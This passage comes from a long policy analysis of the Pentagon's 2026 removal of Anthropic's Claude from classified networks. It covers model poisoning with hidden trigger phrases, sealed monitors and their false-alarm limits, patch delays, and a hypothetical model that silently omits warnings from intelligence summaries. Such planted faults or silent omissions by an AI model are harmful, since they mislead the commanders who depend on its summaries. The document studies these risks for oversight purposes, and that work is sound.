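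The government thus abandoned its claims that Anthropic could alter or stop a running model, but it kept its claim about future versions. It also conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

Model poisoning is a reasonable worry, because testers could easily miss a planted fault that appears only with a phrase they don't know. The court answered that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of task it will perform, and had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. That was a sound basis for deciding the lawsuit, but it doesn't establish that the tests would work against a developer who was trying to beat them. The court's stronger answer was that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new model, so it can keep the old one while it investigates.

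### Withholding the next version

Anthropic can decline to supply another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to. But the government may be able to override a refusal. The Defense Production Act lets it compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence, and at a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, warned that he might use the Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Three days later he ordered the Pentagon to exclude the company instead.

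Withholding a new version is a poor safety measure because the government can keep running the model it already has. If that model is faulty, the new version may fix it, and withholding the new version would leave the fault in place. Threatening to withhold a version is more useful in a negotiation, since the Pentagon wants each new model within 30 days of its public release.

### What is known about other developers

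The court record has much less about other developers' access. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. His January strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" and, according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints". The Pentagon told Anthropic it had to accept similar terms to join GenAI.mil, so Google and xAI, whose models are on the portal, have probably accepted them too.

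Those terms govern how the customer may use the model, but they don't determine what the developer can see. Anthropic forbade many uses and saw nothing, while a developer that permitted every lawful use could still receive records of the model's failures.

OpenAI made a deal with the military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The ruling's only description of OpenAI's safeguards comes from a competitor, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. In an internal memorandum published by The Information, he dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". The memorandum is weak evidence of how well the layer works, because he wrote it within hours of the Pentagon announcing that it was cutting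 ties with Anthropic.

How much OpenAI could see and change would depend on who operates such a layer. If OpenAI's own cleared employees ran a filter inside the classified cloud, and could read its records and change its rules, OpenAI would have some visibility and control that Anthropic lacks. If the Pentagon or a cloud provider ran the filter, OpenAI would be in roughly Anthropic's position after handing it over. Where OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's classified clouds, Microsoft's cleared staff operate the servers, so OpenAI probably depends on Microsoft as Anthropic depends on Amazon.

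### When the developer discovers misalignment

Suppose Anthropic discovers that its public models leave out warnings and suspects that Claude Gov does the same. It can notify the Pentagon and the cloud provider, and train a corrected model to offer them, but it can't install that model or suspend the old one in the meantime. Unless somebody tells it, Anthropic won't know whether the right people read the notice or whether the old model is still in use.

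The Pentagon might also distrust the repair. Some corrections make a model decline requests it used to accept, and an official who fears model poisoning may be unable to tell such a correction from a new restriction. The September appeals ruling makes this worse for developers, because the judges held that building restrictions into a model can count as manipulating it even when the company means well. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), written by lawyers who advise contractors, argues that the government could now treat a supplier's ordinary ability to push updates or cut off access as a supply-chain risk. No court has yet applied the ruling so widely. If the lawyers are right, a developer has a commercial reason to give up remote control even where a customer might have allowed it.

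The government has good reason to refuse remote control, because a connection that let Anthropic repair Claude Gov would also let an attacker who had broken into Anthropic change a model used by the military. It is less clear whether the developer can help more without that connection.

#### Cleared engineers

Cleared Anthropic engineers who study the model's failures inside the network could also help test a repair there. The Pentagon could let them prepare a change but require one of its own officials to approve it.

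The military loses some secrecy because more people learn what it does with the model. It also loses some independence, since an engineer who studies a failed summary may come to question the operation it served. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. A contract could limit these engineers to technical faults, but technical faults are hard to separate from objections to how the model is used. Amodei, for example, presented Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons as a judgement about what Claude could do reliably.

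#### Sealed monitoring

A monitor inside the network could check the model's answers as well as the prompts, and keep its records where neither the developer nor ordinary users could read them. Only a small agreed signal, such as a weekly count of suspicious answers, would leave the network. This would reveal little, although even a count might show when the military was unusually busy.

However, a count may contain too little information to be useful. Suppose the model writes 100,000 summaries a week, 10 of them distorted. A monitor that catches 90% of distorted summaries and wrongly flags one sound summary in a thousand would flag about 9 distorted summaries and 100 sound ones. The number of false alarms would vary by about 10 from week to week by chance alone, so Anthropic couldn't detect the 9 real failures from the total.

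Someone with clearance would therefore have to read the 109 flagged summaries, about one in twelve of which would actually be distorted. If government staff do the reading, the Pentagon keeps its independence but has to pay for the work and act on the results. Claude Gov's monitor already creates records that Anthropic can't see. It would be more useful for this purpose if it also scored answers and a named person had to review the worst-scoring ones.

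#### A duty to notify

A contract could require the developer to report any serious fault it finds in a related public model, and to say which government versions may have it. The government would give up almost no secrecy, because the developer would be sending the information to it. The developer could include an unclassified test, such as an invented newspaper article containing a phrase that triggers the fault, so that government staff could check their own copy the same day without having to tell the developer the result.

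The developer would have the most to lose from admitting a fault, because the customer might respond by banning its products. It would therefore be tempted to wait until it was certain. A deadline would help, as would a promise from the customer not to treat an early warning as evidence of bad faith.

A reciprocal duty would require the government to tell the developer about faults it finds. The reports would help the developer repair the public model too, but the government would have to get each one off the network and might reveal how it uses the model. An exception for sensitive cases would be reasonable, though officials could easily apply it to almost everything. The government could at least confirm that it had received a developer's warning and say whether it had suspended the affected version, so that the developer could tell whether to keep pressing the matter.

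## How quickly military networks install patches

When a developer sends a corrected model, the government has to install it. Little is public about how long that takes. There is more evidence about ordinary software, because the Pentagon sets deadlines for installing patches and auditors sometimes check whether its staff met them.

A patch changes part of a program to remove a known flaw. Patch lag is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on the systems that need it. Auditors seldom measure patch lag directly. They usually check whether a flaw was still present on a certain date, which can reveal very long delays but not the typical delay.

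### The deadlines

US Cyber Command notifies military organizations of serious flaws through a programme called Information Assurance Vulnerability Management. Under an older version of its rules, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015), organizations had five days to acknowledge a notice. They then had 30 days to report their compliance with an *alert*, or 60 days for a less urgent *bulletin*. A *technical advisory* required no report. An organization could meet these deadlines by reporting that it hadn't finished complying. Axonius (2026), which sells software for tracking the notices, says the current deadlines depend on a flaw's category.

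The Pentagon's general instruction, *DoD Vulnerability Management* (DoD, 2020), doesn't set a fixed number of days for installing patches. Each part of the department sets its own schedule but must install any patch that Cyber Command orders. Cyber Command can have a vulnerable system disconnected from the Pentagon's networks. It sends its orders through a subordinate headquarters, the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (formerly JFHQ-DODIN).

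A 2022 presidential memorandum, NSM-8, also let the NSA's director issue binding directives for all national security systems. President Trump rescinded it in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. The director can still issue emergency directives, but the Committee on National Security Systems now issues standing ones. Its members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA. The committee had 90 days to decide which of the NSA's old directives to keep. NSPM-12 doesn't set a general patch deadline either.

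Civilian agencies have more specific deadlines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which issues directives for their unclassified systems, used one to cut the time for fixing critical flaws in internet-facing systems from 30 days to 15, according to MSSP Alert's *Memo to U.S. Federal Agencies*. In 2021 CISA began a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Agencies had to report their progress in fixing these flaws but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. By May 2026 agencies had an average of two to three weeks to fix critical flaws, and officials were considering cutting this to three days, according to a Reuters report cited by Alger (2026).

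The current directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), bases the deadline on four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether anyone has broken in, CyberScoop reports. The directive excludes national security systems and certain other military and intelligence systems.

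| Source of the deadline | Time allowed | Does it apply to classified military networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon alert, 2015 rules | 5 days to acknowledge, 30 to report compliance | Yes |
| Pentagon bulletin, 2015 rules | 5 days to acknowledge, 60 to report compliance | Yes |
| Cyber Command order | Set in each order | Yes |
| CISA's earlier directive on internet-facing systems | 15 days for critical flaws | No |
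| CISA's 2026 directive | 3 days for the most dangerous flaws | No |

The new civilian deadlines become binding by 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP will require cloud providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. These rules should cover the software around a model in an unclassified government cloud, but not the software around a model on SIPRNet.

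### Old flaws on missile-defence networks

The most relevant measurements are in the Pentagon inspector general's 2018 audit, *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System*. It covered only classified networks, which held technical information about missile defense systems.

The auditors visited five of the 104 locations that managed this information. At each one they compared two network scans, taken between one and four months apart in the first half of 2018. If a flaw appeared in both scans, it had not been fixed in the meantime, so the auditors checked whether staff had at least put it on a list of planned repairs with a completion date.

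Three of the five locations had not consistently fixed known flaws. The unfixed critical flaws included one first identified in 1990, another in 2013 and a third in 2016. At one location, staff had until 6 June 2017 to fix a flaw or add it to their list of planned repairs. They had done neither by July 2018, 13 months later.

The auditors reported when someone first identified the 1990 flaw, not when it first appeared on that network. If staff installed a vulnerable system in 2015, the network had the flaw for three years, not 28. That would still be a serious failure, since a scan should have caught such an old flaw as soon as staff connected the system.

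The other two locations passed, but in June 2018 one of them still had medium and low-severity flaws, which it planned to fix by 30 July 2019. The auditors accepted this as timely management of the risk, so a location could comply with the rules and still leave a flaw in place for more than a year.

The audit can't show how common these failures were across all 104 locations, because the auditors didn't choose their five at random. Even if they had, finding problems at three of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The published version also omits the number of flaws at each location, so outsiders can't tell how many patches staff had missed.

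An earlier audit, DoD OIG's *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018), examined seven contractors that held classified and unclassified information about the same systems, and also found systemic weaknesses in how they handled vulnerabilities. This matters for AI because contractors build some of the products that contain models.

### A quick order and a missed device

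In January 2024, the software company Ivanti disclosed flaws in devices that let staff connect to a network over the internet. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) describes how the Pentagon responded to these flaws, which it knew were urgent.

Ivanti privately warned the customers most at risk on 8 January. JFHQ-DODIN issued its first order the next day, before the public announcement on 10 January. CISA issued its first directive to civilian agencies on 19 January, ten days after the military order. This is the closest available comparison between military and civilian agencies, since both had the same flaws in the same products. But it compares only the dates of the orders, not how quickly staff carried them out.

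Ivanti released its first patch on 31 January, three weeks after publicly announcing the vulnerabilities. CISA told civilian agencies the same day to disconnect the devices. Operators of a faulty model would probably face a similar wait while the developer retrained it, and they would have to decide whether to keep using it in the meantime.

The auditors selected eight of the 45 areas into which the Pentagon divides its network, then dropped three. The remaining five generally complied with the orders. The exception was a network for military operations or exercises, whose staff had wrongly reported having no Ivanti devices. Their scan had missed the devices, and their inventory listed them under Juniper, the manufacturer's name when the Pentagon bought them. JFHQ-DODIN later found them with its own scan.

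These devices connect to the internet, so the case is weaker evidence about air-gapped networks than the missile-defence audit is. But it shows that a fast order from headquarters can fail because of an out-of-date name in a local inventory.

### What delays the patches

Inventories are a recurring problem on classified systems too. Air Force Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024) reports that three combatant commands and DISA had mishandled classified mobile devices, and that auditors found inaccurate inventories of them. NSPM-12 now requires every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it annually, but the inventory only has to include the number of systems. An agency could therefore count a Palantir product correctly without knowing which version of Claude it contains.

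The orders also caused delays in the Ivanti case. They used the names of two different products interchangeably, so recipients had to ask which one was meant. Staff had to type lists of malicious internet addresses into their systems by hand because the files weren't machine-readable. JFHQ-DODIN sent the orders over SIPRNet although they contained nothing classified. Some units had no ready access to SIPRNet, so officials had to transfer the orders to an unclassified network before passing them on.

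JFHQ-DODIN used SIPRNet for orders so that organizations would not have to watch three networks. A warning about a model could also be hard to pass between networks, because it would usually start as an unclassified message from the developer and have to reach people who work on a classified network.

Operational need also delays patching. After JFHQ-DODIN found the missed Ivanti devices, the local officials asked for an emergency exception to reconnect them. JFHQ-DODIN approved it, with a plan that limited use of the devices until replacements arrived. The officials left the devices connected longer than the plan allowed. The organization between the local officials and JFHQ-DODIN considered itself a "middle man" and assumed that JFHQ-DODIN was checking compliance. JFHQ-DODIN had the data to check but no process for doing so, and said it had too few tools and staff to monitor these plans.

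Some networks also lack staff who can fix security flaws. MeriTalk reports that all five installations in an audit of Air Force control systems lacked staff with enough cyber expertise, and that some known flaws stayed open as a result. Most owners of the control systems hadn't been told about vulnerabilities they could have addressed.

Old equipment probably contributes to slow patching, but the missile-defence audit provides only indirect evidence. One laboratory's operating system was incompatible with the Pentagon's standard login cards. Staff who had left flaws off their repair lists generally couldn't explain why.

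The audits show that a mandatory fix can be available and still not be installed. This supports the claim that a model on a classified network is harder to correct than one in its developer's cloud, because correction depends on organizations with these patching problems. The audits don't show that isolation slows patching, since they don't compare isolated networks with similar connected ones. None of the causes they identify is the air gap itself, and an unclassified network can also have a bad inventory or an exception that nobody monitors.

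A July 2026 report by the Department of War's inspector general (DoW OIG, 2026) refers to improving how the department addresses vulnerabilities and installs updates, but makes no recommendations.

### Fewer installations to correct

Models in a central cloud may be faster to update than the record on patches suggests. A patch for an office program may have to reach thousands of machines, while a model in a cloud region may be a single service run by one provider.

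Suppose staff have a 1% chance of missing any given installation. They would leave about 100 of 10,000 machines unpatched, but they would have a 97% chance of installing a corrected model everywhere it was needed if that were only three cloud regions. The provider also knows where its regions are, so it doesn't need a network scan to find them.

A missed update or removal does more damage with a centrally hosted model, because everyone using the affected region keeps getting answers from the faulty model. Central hosting also has less of an advantage if the government has copies on disconnected appliances or inside contractors' products, since someone then has to find them all. The Ivanti case is a much better guide to how quickly that would happen.

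The Pentagon's instruction requires its components to calculate their average time to patch. On a large network, that average can hide a few machines that get the patch very late or never. If 990 machines get a patch after 10 days and another 10 get it after 700, the average is about 17 days. If the last 10 never get it and staff average only completed installations, the figure falls to 10 days. For an AI model, a more useful figure would be the date when the last copy of the faulty weights stopped running.

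### Weights need more testing than patches

A software patch usually changes a small part of a program, and the supplier can say which flaw it removes and which files it changes. Staff still test it because patches sometimes break other things. New model weights, by contrast, can change the model's answer to any question.

It is also harder to check that the repair worked. Under the Pentagon's instruction, staff compare scans from before and after a patch, but a scan can't show how a model's new weights behave.

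The operator of the model that omits warnings when a report contains a certain phrase might want 95% confidence that the corrected model does this in fewer than one in 1,000 such reports. The corrected model would have to summarize about 3,000 varied reports containing the phrase without omitting a warning. At 30 seconds a summary, 10 copies of the model could produce them in two and a half hours. A person who spent five minutes checking each summary would need 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

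Several reviewers could share the work, and software could check for warnings that the testers had planted in the reports, so a test for this fault could be done within days. It would not show whether the retraining had made the model worse at translating documents or more willing to invent facts. Each of those needs its own test, and nobody can test for every possible change. The operator has to decide how much testing is enough while the old model is either still in use or switched off.

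Patches for the serving software are much more like the patches the audits examined, because flaws in this software can get standard vulnerability numbers, appear in scans and lead to orders to fix them by a certain date. A provider that neglects other patches may well neglect these too.

### Faults that the deadlines overlook

The patch system deals with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, and it works best for flaws numbered in the public catalogue. A model's bad judgement doesn't fit easily into either category.

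CISA's directive doesn't apply to classified networks, but by its four questions, the fault in the model that omits warnings would be among the least urgent, even if commanders were relying on the summaries. The model isn't exposed to the public internet, and its fault would probably have no catalogue number and gives no attacker control of the server. If the model learned the fault by accident, there may also be no attack to automate.

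Asking how exposed a system is makes sense for ordinary software, because isolation makes many flaws less urgent. But exposure is a poor guide to the risk from a misaligned model, which can do harm without an outside attacker.

The Pentagon's instruction has a somewhat better test, because it covers loss of integrity as well as of secrecy and availability. An official could argue that a distorted summary is a loss of integrity. But the instruction also directs staff to rate the severity of flaws with a scoring system designed for software vulnerabilities, and it has no rule for scoring a model that gives bad advice. Until someone writes one, the deadline for correcting a model will probably depend on whether an official regards its behaviour as a security problem.

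## Dependence on a deployed model and the withdrawal of Claude

Officials may hesitate to switch off a model whose behaviour they consider a security problem if their staff can't work without it. Mission dependence is the damage an organization's operations would suffer if a model stopped working. It grows with the amount of work that would stop and the time needed to resume it by other means.

The analyst who asks for a summary of the week's reports about a foreign port might depend on the model in four ways:

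- *No approved substitute.* Officials have not authorized any other model on the network for this work.
- *Workflows and prompts built on one model.* Her office has saved instructions that produce summaries in a fixed layout, and another program reads that layout to put the results on a map. A different model may arrange its answers differently, and then the map stops working.
- *Trained users.* She has learned which of the model's answers to check, and she may be out of practice at reading 200 reports herself.
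- *Operations under way.* A ship is due at the port tomorrow, and her commander needs the summary today.

Authorizing a second model in advance gives the analyst something to switch to, but her office still has to rework its saved instructions, and she has to learn what mistakes the new model tends to make. If the switch is needed during an operation, officials have to delay it until the operation ends or accept worse support while she and her office adjust.

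The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude in 2026 involved all four kinds of dependence. It is the only large public case of a government removing a frontier model from its classified networks.

### How much depended on Claude

Claude's most important military use was inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and order the strike from the same screen.

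Every US combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

Claude was the language model in Maven. Maven's language tools let users ask questions about documents they uploaded, set up assistants with access to particular data, and build automated functions without writing code. CSIS cites an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. If the official is right, switching off Claude would have slowed targeting severely, but Maven would have kept working.

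The military had no ready substitute for Claude. It was the only AI model then in use on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. Microsoft had announced GPT-5.2 in its secret and top-secret clouds six weeks before the order to remove Claude. Both reports can be true, because a model on a classified cloud isn't a substitute until officials have authorized it for the work and an integrator has connected it to the users' tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said of this period that "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily".

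Michael says the Pentagon's leaders recognized the problem only after the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael worried the software might go down or refuse a request during the next operation like it. He told Hegseth, and described the reaction as "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". The Pentagon had by then been using Claude Gov for about ten months. Michael attributed Anthropic's position partly to its practice of sending engineers to work alongside users, which its competitors had done less.

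### The order and its moving deadline

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. According to PBS, he gave the Pentagon six months because its military platforms already contained the technology. Judson, Wingrove and Eastland report in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* that Hegseth gave Anthropic the same period to hand over its services to another provider.

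Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued the detailed instructions in a memorandum on 6 March. It gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors the same time to stop using them in their Pentagon work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The deadline was therefore 2 September.

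Breaking Defense (2026) later obtained a second memorandum from Davies, stamped 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The two texts are almost identical, but the second omits the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth order the withdrawal |
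| 28 February | 1 | The US and Israel attack Iran |
| 6 March | 7 | Davies sets a deadline of 2 September |
| 2 April | 34 | Davies moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 1 May | 63 | The Pentagon announces agreements with other AI companies for its classified networks |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 29 September | 214 | The second deadline expires |
| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

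Davies also allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). They were limited to mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

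Like the gradual removal itself, these conditions suit a contract dispute but would be dangerous if the model were misaligned. A targeting cell with no other model would have the best case for an exemption, but a distorted summary could also do the most harm there. An office that used the model to edit newsletters would have to stop at once. A plan for reducing the risk might help if it required a person to check every answer, but a unit that processes too many reports to read without AI probably couldn't do that.

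Because Davies must approve every exemption, the requests at least all go to one place. If her office kept a complete list, it would know where Claude was still running with permission, but not where someone had overlooked it.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States went to war the day after the order. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what was possible before the system existed. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarize them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis, although a human was still involved in the decisions.

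Officials often used Maven's AI tools to prepare one-page briefs, which they passed up the chain of command, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. If a model left a warning out of a brief, commanders several levels up would not see it and would have little reason to check the original reports.

The war probably kept the Pentagon from considering an immediate stop to its use of Claude, but it doesn't explain the whole delay, because Trump and Hegseth had already allowed six months for the withdrawal when the war began.

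### Staff who delayed

Some users didn't want to give up Claude. In a Reuters story published by Military Times, a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official said colleagues were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff had gone back to searching datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

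Others expected the government to change its mind. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a competitor or remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Mixed signals from the administration may have encouraged them to wait. As late as 3 September, Michael had to reaffirm the ban after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

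Unlike some others, the Marine Corps did not delay. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that on 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven. His statement shows that the Marine Corps had decided within three weeks, but not whether it already had a replacement or how much it had used Claude before.

Users could resist removing a model because of a hidden fault even more than because of a contract dispute. Those who find the model helpful every day will doubt a warning about a fault they have never seen, especially if the evidence comes from tests on the public version.

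### Testing the replacements

The Pentagon began testing other models at the start of March. According to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, 25 "power users" from five regional commands compared models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. An unnamed senior official said the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that adjusting the prompts for each model improved the results. The official gave no scores but said the users objected less than the Pentagon had expected.

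These tests are useful for choosing a product but are weak evidence about safety. They measured which models users preferred, and users may prefer a summary that omits an inconvenient warning because it is shorter and more pleasant to read. An average of five people per command would also be unlikely to notice a fault that appears in one report in 10,000.

Reports also differ on what users thought of the replacements. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, according to Vincent, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". The models may have improved in between, and Grok could be both fast and inconsistent. But neither source is neutral, since the contractor was complaining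 about the order and Michael was defending it.

### Conflicting accounts of the end

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, describes the 90% as a share of the department's classified AI workload but does not explain how the Pentagon measured it. If the Pentagon counted queries to the models, a few busy systems could account for most of the 90% while dozens of small tools still ran on Claude.

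On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. The BBC had asked because several people, including former officials and contractors, had said that Claude was still widely used. They said the Pentagon had used it as recently as the week before, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran.

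These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The 29 September deadline fell in the week the sources described, so staff could have used Claude on the Monday and lost it by the weekend. The sources also said Claude was embedded in Maven, but the BBC's report doesn't establish that Maven was still using it in that final week. If it was, Michael's claim about Maven was wrong or applied to only some of its users. Otherwise, Claude was running in other tools, which would be consistent with his remaining 10%. The public evidence doesn't show which is right.

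It's also unclear whether all use ended. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael was less definite than the department had been in October. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the website Freedom Bunker. He may only have been repeating his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid military work. Still, his answer doesn't rule out other uses, such as finding flaws in software, and the October statement doesn't mention exemptions.

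The 220-day figure therefore measures the time from the order to the Pentagon's announcement. Use of Claude on classified networks may have ended some days before the announcement, or continued under an exemption.

### Minutes or months

Estimates of how hard it would be to replace Claude differed widely. Scientific American estimated that swapping models would take minutes, and Palantir claims that its software works with many models. But sources in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, published before the order, expected the military to need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks.

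The two estimates cover different amounts of work. Palantir's commercial customers choose from a catalogue of models, so an administrator can send questions to another one by changing a setting. That setting is of little use on a classified network with only one approved model. Even when a second model is available, the existing prompts may not suit it. If the port analyst's map program is built to read a list and the new model puts a sentence before the list, the program may fail or misread the first item. An engineer can correct one such prompt in an hour, but an office with 200 saved workflows, each needing half a day of rework and testing, would need five engineers for a month.

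According to Reuters' sources, Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The developers had to rebuild parts of Maven while losing the tool they had used to build them. Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone could not determine how long the work would take.

Later reports suggest that Maven's move off Claude took roughly three to four and a half months. On 25 May, 87 days after the order, The Star still described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven. If Michael's "months ago" on 10 September meant at least two months, Maven had moved by about 10 July, 133 days after the order. This estimate depends on one unverified statement by an official and a news report that may have been slightly out of date, but it is much closer to the three months given by the sources than to the minutes given by the magazine.

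Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, also sided with the longer estimates. She told the BBC that the time the withdrawal took was a sign that such models are "not just plug and play". She is probably right about Maven, but the total of 220 days is weaker support for her view, because some staff delayed on purpose and the Pentagon itself postponed a deadline.

### A planned replacement, not an emergency stop

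The Pentagon kept using Claude while it looked for alternatives, so the 220 days measure how long it took to replace a working model, not how long an emergency stop would take. Staff inside the network could probably have suspended Claude on the first day. That would have left Maven without a language model at the start of a war, for about three months or more if the replacement had taken as long as it did.

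A real emergency would probably shorten that gap. Officials could review a substitute ahead of other work, and staff would have less reason to expect the decision to be reversed. But users would have no help from the old model while they rebuilt their workflows, and engineers might have to check whether its past mistakes had got into the new system.

Whether the Pentagon would stop using a faulty model is harder to infer from the case. Davies's first memorandum called Anthropic's AI an unacceptable risk but gave commanders six months to remove it from systems that included those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. If officials believed that the running model was dangerous, they let their dependence on it outweigh the danger, and they might do so again with a misaligned model. If they mainly wanted to punish a supplier over contract terms, as a federal judge concluded in August, the six-month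 period is weak evidence of how they would treat a real fault.

Michael argued in court that Anthropic might corrupt a future version of Claude, which is consistent with a third explanation. Someone who feared only future versions could sensibly keep the installed one, because Anthropic had no way to change it. The lack of urgency would then be specific to this dispute, since a misaligned model would already be dangerous when delivered.

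### Keeping several models approved

The Pentagon's remedy is to have several models on its classified networks. Michael has promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model". He said on a podcast in March that he wanted every supplier on the same terms because he needed "redundancy".

The main safety benefit of a tested substitute is that officials can act on weaker evidence of a fault. They can suspend a suspect model the same day and restore it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. If they have only one model, they may wait for proof before switching it off, and proof could take weeks.

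This works only if the substitute can do the same job. In September, Michael praised the replacements for having "different attributes depending on the mission", and the official who described the tests said the Pentagon might find that different models suit different situations. If the Pentagon assigns ChatGPT to intelligence summaries and Grok to urgent searches, it will have two models, but each task may still depend on one of them. To avoid that, the port analyst's office would have to keep prompts for a second model and regularly use that model for real work, perhaps one day a month. That would also give her some practice with the second model's mistakes.

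Several models can also share a fault. Developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so models from different companies can learn the same error. An instruction hidden in a document may fool more than one of them. Little is public about how often the models on classified networks fail together, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that each model has an 8% chance of developing a serious fault of its own in a given year, and that there is a 2% chance of a fault that affects all models. The chance that every model an agency has will be faulty that year is:

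- about 10% with one model
- about 2.6% with two
- about 2.0% with five.

Most of the benefit comes from the second model. Further models add almost nothing, because they can't reduce the 2% chance of the shared fault.

Some shared faults would come from the software around the models. Palantir was the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." If Palantir's software dropped the last page of long reports before passing them to the models, every model would miss any warnings on that page. In March, as the Pentagon was removing Claude and so relying less on one model, it made Maven a permanent budget programme, which increased its reliance on Palantir as the integrator.

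Running two models on the same reports could reveal faults that neither developer knows about. If one summary mentions a warning and the other doesn't, a person can check the original. However, in the Pentagon's tests, models often responded differently to the same prompt, so reviewers would see many harmless differences. The method also fails when both models leave out the same warning. It is probably worth the extra computing for briefs that go to senior commanders, but not for every routine summary.

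Each extra model also needs its own approvals, updates, tests and server space, and may itself need correcting. If staff neglect the spare, they may find in an emergency that it is a year old and has a known fault. An agency with limited staff is probably better off maintaining two models well than listing eight as available, as long as the two come from different developers and each important task can run on either.

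## Orders that remove a supplier's software across government

The US government had ordered products removed from its systems several times before it withdrew Claude. Some orders required staff to disconnect a product immediately, even if they had no substitute. Others required them to replace it but allowed them to keep using it in the meantime. Disconnecting a product took hours or days, and replacing one usually took months or years.

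### Orders to disconnect

In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, which carried the company's genuine signature. On 13 December, CISA issued an emergency directive ordering civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. The agencies then had to search for intruders without one of their usual monitoring tools.

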